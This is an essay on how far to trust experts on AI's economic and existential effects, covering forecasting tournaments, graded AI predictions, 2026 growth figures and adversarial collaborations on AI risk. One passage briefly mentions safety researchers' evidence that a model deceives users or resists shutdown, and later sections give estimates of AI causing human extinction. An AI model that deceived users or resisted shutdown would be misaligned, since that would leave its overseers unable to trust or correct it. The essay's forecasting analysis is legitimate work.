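The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize and later promoted vitamin C as a cure for cancer and the common cold. Such experts easily mislead listeners because they have real expertise in another field.

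Ballantyne accepts that many important questions belong to more than one field. The question of how AI will affect growth is one of them. He advises people who work on such questions to lower their confidence and to test their answers on a colleague from another of the relevant fields. If the colleague finds the answer plausible, the expert has more reason to believe it.

Critics reply that people are sometimes justified in rejecting expert advice from outside their own field. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant for a patient under the care of a blood specialist. The blood specialist rejects the advice because she knows the patient can't get enough nourishment to survive the procedure. She can do this without claiming to know more about cancer, because the recommendation left out a fact about this patient, and the two fields share enough medicine for her to see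 why it matters.

An economist can contribute to the debate about AI in the same way, by pointing out that a forecast of 30% growth leaves out the tasks machines can't do. An AI researcher can point out that a growth model leaves out AI workers that a company can copy. Neither needs to master the other's field to make such a point. They would need to know much more about it to say how large the effect will be, and Acemoglu's ten-year assumption and AI executives' growth forecasts are both claims of that kind.

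*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, January 2026) proposes a theory of how experts go wrong when they leave their own field without noticing. They meet a problem that looks familiar but has different causes, and they apply reasoning that would be sound in their own field. Thinking harder may not help, because they would still be using the same mistaken model of what causes what. The theory predicts that they will do worse than novices, who at least know that the problem is unfamiliar. Mars expects the danger to be greatest when the two fields share a vocabulary, when people want an immediate answer and when feedback is slow.

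The dispute about AI meets all three conditions, and the theory applies to both sides. Economists may classify research machines that firms buy as "capital", as Byrnes complains, and predict that wages will rise as they did with earlier machines. AI researchers may see performance on a set of tests double every few months and expect the economy to follow a similar curve. But more computing power can raise test scores without changing how hospitals treat patients.

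Mars offers no new data, and some of the earlier evidence suggests the opposite. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence, apparently because they have learned its limits from clear feedback. Both accounts could be true if some fields have more obvious boundaries than others. A structural engineer can easily see that a question about chemicals belongs to someone else, whereas "growth" and "productivity" sound familiar to almost everyone.

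Tetlock's results also weaken the case against experts who judge questions outside their own fields. In his original study, experts forecasting in their own fields struggled to predict better than experts from other fields. Where specialists have little forecasting skill, an outsider's forecast may be no worse than theirs, but that is a reason to doubt both.

### Following a consensus

In 2018 Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who became a researcher on biological risks, argued that people should defer to experts much more than most do. He thinks a person's own impression should count no more than that of anyone equally well informed. For example, someone who notices that none of the neighbours has put the bins out has probably got the wrong day. He thinks people should weigh each group of experts by how well placed it is to know, and move their beliefs towards the idealised consensus that results.

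Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accepted much of this in principle but thought people would go wrong in practice. They first have to decide who the experts are, and Lewis admitted that this choice can determine the answer. He gave the example of belief in God. Most people believe, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do, at least in the United States.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Forming a consensus from the two groups requires deciding how much weight each deserves. Habryka put a lot of weight on general reasoning skill, and said he might trust a superforecaster who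 had studied cold fusion for a week over an average physicist. Lewis put more weight on specialised knowledge, because he thought being good at chess doesn't make someone good at Go.

Habryka also worried about what would happen if everyone deferred. As in the example of the two experts, people who believe something only because others do add no information, so a group can become very sure of a claim that few members have checked.

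Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* suggests asking whether anyone who could correct a mistaken consensus would gain by doing so. An investor who spots a mispriced share can make money, so obvious mistakes don't last long. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, where officials had little to gain personally from getting monetary policy right and outsiders couldn't profit by correcting it. He therefore sided with critics who thought the policy too tight.

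This test gives some support to people who distrust economists' silence about advanced AI, if journals do discourage work on it. But it also counts against the rapid-change view. Investors can profit from predicting an economic transformation before others do, and Tyler Cowen noted in 2025 that market prices didn't suggest investors expected one soon. The test is also easy to abuse, because almost every institution has bad incentives. Finding one shows how a consensus could be wrong, but a critic still has to show that the alternative is better.

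*Disciplined iconoclasm* (2025), a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes this point with the stock market. Investors often value a company highly and later decide that it was a bad bet. The market is often wrong, yet very few people can beat it, because that requires finding mistakes before everyone else does without making worse ones. The post argues that the same is true of ideas. Each bet against a consensus takes a lot of research, so people who make many such bets will probably do most of them badly.

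Many AI-risk advocates belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The post's author accuses the movement's members of being too ready to reject established views. In the comments, the author gave their reasoning about AGI an F, complaining that many had apparently never heard of the view that today's language models won't lead to AGI. A commenter replied that Daniel Kokotajlo had himself given a 30–40% chance that the current approach would peter out. The author answered that Kokotajlo still expected researchers to overcome any such obstacle within five to ten years.

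The stock-market analogy is a good warning that catching experts in one mistake is not enough, but it exaggerates how hard other kinds of consensus are to beat. A consensus is harder to beat where people discover their mistakes quickly. Investors who are wrong lose money, often within months, while economists who misjudge the growth rate of 2040 will face no consequences for many years. Economists have had many chances to test their consensus about the effects of ordinary technologies, but none to test their consensus about machines that can do every job.

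It also matters how many expert views a forecast contradicts. Moll and Imas depart from the usual economic view mainly on what the technology can do. Someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth and then human extinction within a few years disagrees with the majority of experts in several fields, and needs good evidence for each disagreement.

### Four questions with different experts

In *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), Cowen observed that national security specialists deal with dangerous risks all the time, yet he had not seen large numbers of them resign to warn about AI. This is weak evidence, since specialists who had never studied the question would stay silent whether or not AI was dangerous. Cowen also listed his own starting assumptions, including that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intelligence is by no means the dominant factor in human affairs. He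 thought most people's views on AI depend on such assumptions because "they have nowhere else to turn", and asked who is an expert in judging between them.

Nobody is an expert on the whole argument, but it contains at least four separate questions, and there are experts on most of them.

| Question | Who has relevant evidence | How soon they learn whether they were right | Assumption that would have to fail |
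|---|---|---|---|
| What will AI models be able to do? | AI researchers and independent evaluators | Within months, as companies release new models | Tests resemble real work, and past trends continue |
| How fast will people adopt them? | Economists and historians of technology, and managers who buy AI systems | Months for surveys, years for changes in how firms work | People have to reorganise their work before AI can do much of it |
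| How much will output grow? | Growth economists | Months for ordinary growth, decades or longer for a new regime | Some essential tasks still need people |
| How will superhuman systems behave? | No field directly, though safety researchers study weaker systems | Not until such systems exist | The behaviour of weaker systems is a guide to that of stronger ones |

**Capability.** AI researchers and evaluators come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions here, because they can check their expectations against every new model. They still make large mistakes, as Kokotajlo did about the acceleration METR estimated in November. Their feedback is better for test scores than for useful work, as the gap between METR's trend and OpenAI's own records suggests. Evaluators therefore deserve more trust about next year's test results than about which jobs AI will be able to do in ten years.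 Economists have no special authority here, and an economist who assumes that AI will improve slowly should get the evidence from people who study AI.

AI researchers are outsiders on the question of how AI gets adopted. They may know what a model can do on the day of its release, but that gives them little insight into why a hospital hasn't bought it. Economists and historians can draw on the record of earlier technologies, which required people to redesign their work. That requirement could weaken if AI systems did the redesigning, or if new firms built around AI replaced the old ones. Surveys of who uses AI, and for what, would show such a change within a few years. The historical record is a poorer guide to how AI companies use their own models.

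Quarterly output figures test economists' growth forecasts for ordinary years, but tell them little about whether growth could become ten times faster, because such large changes in growth have been rare. Economists are still worth hearing on this question because their theory shows what the answer depends on. Anyone who predicts 30% growth implicitly assumes something about how many tasks machines can do and how much the remaining tasks limit growth. An AI researcher may know more about the first and an economist about the second, so joint work is more useful than a forecast from either alone.

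No expert has observed a superhuman system, so nobody has a track record of predicting how one behaves. Safety researchers can learn quickly whether a method works on today's models, and their evidence deserves weight when they say that a particular model deceives its users or resists shutdown. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether stronger systems will behave the same way. A career in machine learning or economics doesn't settle that question, so near-certainty deserves strong skepticism, whether it comes from Yudkowsky or Yann LeCun.

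Waiting for events may not settle this last question quickly either. In 1997, nuclear specialists studied by Tetlock and colleagues put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Yet someone who had thought the two estimates equally plausible should then have favoured the lower one by only 52 to 48. A single use would have favoured the higher one by 72 to 28. Similarly, a few years without an AI catastrophe would do little to show whether 1% or 10% is the better estimate of the risk, though they would count heavily against anyone who had been nearly certain of a catastrophe by then.

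## What the forecasting record shows

Both sides have made predictions for specific dates, some of which have passed. There are now many results to check forecasts of AI capabilities against, a few for forecasts of economic effects, and none for forecasts of extinction. A forecaster can be accurate about one of these and badly wrong about another, so critics who call the advocates overconfident need to specify which kind of prediction they mean.

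### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions in four stages, working in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The tournament ended on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

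The organisers could reward accuracy only on questions that would soon have answers. For questions about dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the others' forecasts and scored higher for accurate predictions.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and four of those were about AI's results on tests. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the result AI later achieved.

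| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group expected these results, but the experts came closer. Someone who trusted the two groups equally on AI progress in 2022 should have shifted to about 79 to 21 in the experts' favour after the Olympiad result alone, because the experts had given it nearly four times the probability that the other group had. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives 65 to 1, but that overstates the experts' advantage. The scores rose together because the same kind of model kept improving, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent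 ones.

The experts' advantage disappears across the full set of 38 questions, where superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may tend to expect quick progress in the technology they follow, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

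Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individually they failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, though still no better than extending the trend.

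That result gives some support to both camps. Extending the trend favours the advocates on test scores, which have been rising steeply, and the economists on economic growth, which has long been steady.

### Who was too slow

Superforecasters had already underestimated AI before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would score on tests such as MATH, and superforecasters missed by the widest margin. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

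Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
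| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

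Todd has a stake in the conclusion that almost everybody's forecasts were too slow. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. He also writes a newsletter about AGI, and he chose which forecasts to score. But he reports his own misses, two of which were much too slow, and the tournament's organisers, who had not made his argument, also found that forecasts were too slow.

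AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd attributes his mistakes partly to this uncertainty. He often set his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how steady progress affects test scores. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, an equal step later may take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

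The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

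Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. He suggests that someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. That is a generous reading of forecasts that could take up to three times as long as promised to come true. An error of that size would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether it has one year or three to prepare, but it is still much smaller than the error on the mathematicians' problem, which came 28 years earlier than forecast.

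### A test of the worried forecasters

Most of the groups in Todd's comparison don't hold the rapid-change view. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that tests people who do. The 421 respondents had forecast how AI would develop in 2025, and most had found the survey through the AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

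If the advocates generally exaggerate what AI can do, this group should have guessed too high. On five tests, its median forecasts were mixed:

- FrontierMath reached 40.7%, against a forecast of 40%.
- RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts score 1, reached 1.13, against 1.1.
- SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, reached 80.9%, against 88%.
- OSWorld, a test of using a computer, reached 72.6%, against 60%.
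- Cybench, which uses cybersecurity competitions, reached 82%, against 62%.

The group was too optimistic on only one of the five tests. Its 40% forecast for FrontierMath was also higher than the one Todd made months later for the end of the following year. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer the shorter timelines.

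Outside the tests, respondents underestimated some changes and overestimated another. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, and it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

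These results are strong evidence against the claim that worried forecasters exaggerate what AI will be able to do a year ahead. Individual forecasters may still be overconfident, because a group's median can be accurate even when its members are far too sure of themselves. Nicholas Carlini's readers, for example, gave ranges that were too narrow regardless of what they believed about AI. Epoch wrote its review with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which both take the rapid-change view seriously, but the test scores are public.

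Even a specialist can revise a forecast too quickly after a surprise. In January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast that the longest time horizon METR measured would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought 24 hours was much too conservative. METR's November estimate was up to 27 hours, only a little above her original forecast, though it was based on harder tasks.

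### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about how AI might develop. He described chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and later teams of AI agents that check each other's work. He expected that by 2023 companies would earn back training costs of over $100 million within about a year, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

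*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades the predictions for 2022 to 2024 in Kokotajlo's story. Of 35 predictions, 19 were fully right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024, as one would expect for predictions further ahead. The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition, and some predictions were vague, such as "the hype is building". Still, the grader rated every wrong prediction as at least somewhat speculative, so Kokotajlo got none of the easy ones wrong.

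Kokotajlo overestimated changes in industry and society more than he overestimated AI's abilities, which the grader thought he had underestimated if anything. He predicted that many new chip factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but only seven opened from 2022 to 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips. In an interview with Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he also accepted that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He had expected AI to produce so much of it that political groups would split into separate parts of the internet, each with its own technology.

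Kokotajlo correctly expected AI to have little effect on the economy. He told Collier that he had specifically predicted no GDP growth from AI in 2026. He had also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by then, and said that the number was already in the billions. His GDP prediction contradicts critics who assume that anyone who expects rapid AI progress must also expect an immediate economic boom.

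People remember the 2021 story partly because so much of it came true. It is hard to tell how much of that was luck without a list of the other scenarios people wrote that year. Kokotajlo said he was lucky to get some of the exact years right. His next scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because it became famous before anyone could check it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of events in the scenario would take about eighteen months. In July they raised the estimate to roughly 75%, or sixteen months. In the scenario, software models reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion, but its market value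 reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario.

*AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of progress, as its critics suspected, but most forecasts underestimated it by much more. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts and says progress has run at 70–90% of its predicted pace, a range he takes from the forecasters' own *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). He also notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In February the forecasters thought AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario, but by November they thought it was ahead. The estimate of overall pace therefore depends heavily on which measures they include, and the scenario's later, more dramatic predictions are still untested.

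Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this good record will be less useful from now on. Advocates predicted AI's abilities well by taking steep graphs seriously, but they did much worse on politics and culture. *AI 2027* had China merging its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the main Chinese developers still compete with one another. Nardo thinks the course of AI increasingly depends on things that can't be predicted from graphs of test scores, such as how voters respond to job losses and whether the United States and China negotiate. If Nardo is right, advocates should be less confident about catastrophe than about next year's models, because whether people prevent a catastrophe depends largely on politics.

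### Predictions that came too early

Other collections of forecasts make believers in fast change look much worse. The standard example is a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by about 2021. Radiologists are still at work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous online record of prominent predictions, lists this as a miss. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by August 2026 was right, a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

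*2025 in AI predictions* lists more failures:

- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.
- Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- An online commentator gave the AI agent Manus six months to become reliable enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs.
- Another gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025.

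The collection's author warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress. This explains much of the conflict with Todd's results. A list of striking predictions mostly records what the boldest people said, while a forecasting panel also includes people who would never have volunteered a prediction. Both can be accurate, but neither is a fair sample of AI-risk advocates. Musk and Amodei run AI companies and have commercial reasons to promise fast progress.

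Grading predictions as right or wrong also hides the size of the error. The commentator who thought a Millennium problem was likely to be solved in 2025 was about nine months too early, whereas the median researcher in the survey was 28 years too late. A list of failed predictions would include the first but probably leave out the second until 2054.

The annual State of AI Report avoids part of the selection problem by publishing about ten predictions each year and grading them all. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because being right 48% of the time would indicate overconfidence if they had given each prediction a 90% chance, but not if they had given each a 40% chance.

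The failed forecasts do support one of the economists' points. Hinton's forecast and the one about white-collar jobs were about replacing workers, which requires far more than an AI that scores well on a test. A radiologist, for example, has duties besides reading scans. Forecasters who treat an occupation as a single task will keep predicting its end too early, even when they are right about the task.

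### The economy in late 2026

According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. The average since 1947 is 3.1%.

The U.S. economy grew at a fast 4.3% pace in the third quarter of 2026, but one quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. It went from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second and back to 0.2% by the fourth (Courtenay Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government first estimated growth for the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised the estimate to 4.3% a month later.

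AI did not supply all of the growth, either. Spending on data centres counts towards GDP while companies build them, whether or not the finished systems make anyone more productive. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which analyses the first estimate, describes AI investment as a big contributor. But much of the money went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, so the net effect was smaller. The main change from the previous quarter was that firms added more unsold goods to their stocks.

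Output rose by about 1% in the third quarter, far less than the nearly 7% a quarter that explosive growth of 30% a year would require. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario is harder to rule out, because it begins with growth of 4.2% a year. Several years at the third quarter's pace would be real evidence for that scenario.

AI revenue is still too small to change the size of the US economy much. A combined $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic is about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion economy, and some of that money comes from abroad. AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, although that share grew faster than most forecasters expected. A Forecasting Research Institute panel expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030.

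Economists who forecast modest effects have therefore been right so far. But Todd and Kokotajlo also expected no large effect on GDP by 2026, and Todd reports that employment has not changed much either. In 2025, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize predicted that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until around 2029, but that US growth would not exceed 15% in any year up to then. The current figures count against anyone who promised an economic transformation by 2026. Some economists expect 3% growth in 2035 and some technologists expect 30%, but the figures can't show which group is right, because both mostly expected a year like this one.

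### From test scores to extinction

The tournament's participants also estimated the risk from AI, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the institute, gives the medians. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
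| A catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts rated extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But when Hadshar's colleagues asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The participants' accuracy so far doesn't help in choosing between their estimates. The institute divided the participants into four groups according to their accuracy on the settled questions, and found no relationship between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

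Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were about AI. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs once there is little risk of being proved wrong. It is the best evidence in the tournament for the charge of overconfidence, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks that AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses humans has no reason to expect anything strange in the first two years.

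In 2026, people who work on AI safety argued over whether superforecasters' low estimates of the risk deserve any weight. Those who would ignore the estimates said that skill in predicting elections and wars hasn't carried over to AI, where superforecasters have repeatedly guessed too low. Some who had talked to superforecasters found that the forecasters knew little about AI and relied on how rarely new technologies have caused extinctions. These critics thought that was the wrong reference class, because superhuman AI is more like the arrival of a new species than another technology.

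Others replied that this assumes the conclusion. Superforecasters disagree about whether AI is like a new species, so an advocate can't use that comparison to dismiss them. Predicting a catastrophe also requires judgement about regulation, adoption and politics, and nobody has a good record on all of these. The defenders agreed that the test results should shift some trust towards the specialists who did better. They asked how much, and whether the questions those specialists did better on resemble the question of extinction.

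The tournament gives a rough answer. Afterwards, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AGI, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, arrives by 2070.

| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

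If recent progress convinced the superforecasters that AGI was certain by 2070, and they changed nothing else, their estimate would rise more than fourfold, but only to 1%. The experts' estimate on the same assumption is six times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives, and test scores have little bearing on that. The gap is much smaller in the estimates for 2200, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how long a catastrophe would take. These figures are approximate because only 21 to 23 experts answered the questions, and the wording differed slightly from the tournament's.

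The experts' higher estimates may also partly reflect who took part, since people willing to spend months debating existential risk may be unusually open to the idea that a catastrophe is coming. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

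The format of the question can also change the estimates. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among the participants, since most experts had already considered the question and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But a commenter pointed out that even a much weaker effect could change an estimate a thousandfold. The difference between 0.38% and 3% looks less meaningful if rewording the question could produce a larger one.

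Reciprocal scoring seems to support the lower estimates, since in both groups the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. But knowing what one's colleagues think is useful evidence about the future only if the colleagues are right. The top fifth also included only five experts, and superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known well.

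A reader of the announcement noted that Nuño Sempere's forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd had both done very well in general forecasting contests, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and might reflect the social circles involved.

Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. These systems could eventually provide estimates that don't depend on who volunteers for a tournament. But Alexander says researchers still need to learn how quickly the systems' accuracy declines on less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred first. Questions about extinction are even less like those on which human or AI forecasters have a track record.

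More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he has, the experts will again have been clearly more accurate about AI progress. The extinction forecasts for the same year will be much less informative. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.0001% and experts at 0.02%, so if humanity survives, both groups will have been almost equally accurate.

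## Why argument has not settled the matter, and what to do meanwhile

The 2022 tournament also tested persuasion, because its organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasons well. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. Asterisk reports that the median superforecaster at first put the chance at 5% and the median AI expert put it at 25%. After months of discussion, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the experts' was still 25%, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

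Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, partly blamed the tournament's format, in an account that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He complained that participants had to spread their efforts over 59 questions, when he wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Many colleagues suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to research, the man began to think the problem might be solvable, but he probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

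### Two months of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were worried about AI. The subject changed from growth to whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

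Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours over eight weeks, arguing on a forum and having a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out at the time.

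Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could accurately summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out one important argument, the first on the worried group's list, which was that survival requires many things to go right. Like Carlsmith and Soares, the two sides were multiplying probabilities from opposite defaults, one of survival and the other of catastrophe.

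Persuasion is slow in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried such collaboration reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could test their theories with new studies, but the people arguing about AI had only forecasts and each other's reasoning.

Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main disagreements:

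- how long it will take AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant area;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The medians show where the two groups part.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
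| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they were almost equally pessimistic about the next thousand years, so the 405-year gap in the third row is the study's most informative result. The sceptics thought people would stay in charge for centuries after machines could outthink them at nearly everything, partly because some tasks would still need humans and partly because acting on the physical world takes more than intelligence.

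Rosenberg and colleagues traced this disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction. The worried group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more. Koçak and colleagues add that both this study and their own work on podcast interviews suggest the disagreement is not mainly moral.

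### Weak arguments and strong priors

An August 2026 essay in Asterisk explained the stalemate simply: "Our arguments are weak." The writer must be the economist Matt Clancy, because he is a sceptic who recalls taking part in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth, *The Great Inflection?*, in which Clancy argued against Tamay Besiroglu. He says people are still exchanging the same arguments about bottlenecks and the limits of intelligence. He thinks their beliefs come mostly from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. That evidence gives each person a prior, the probability they assign to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it.

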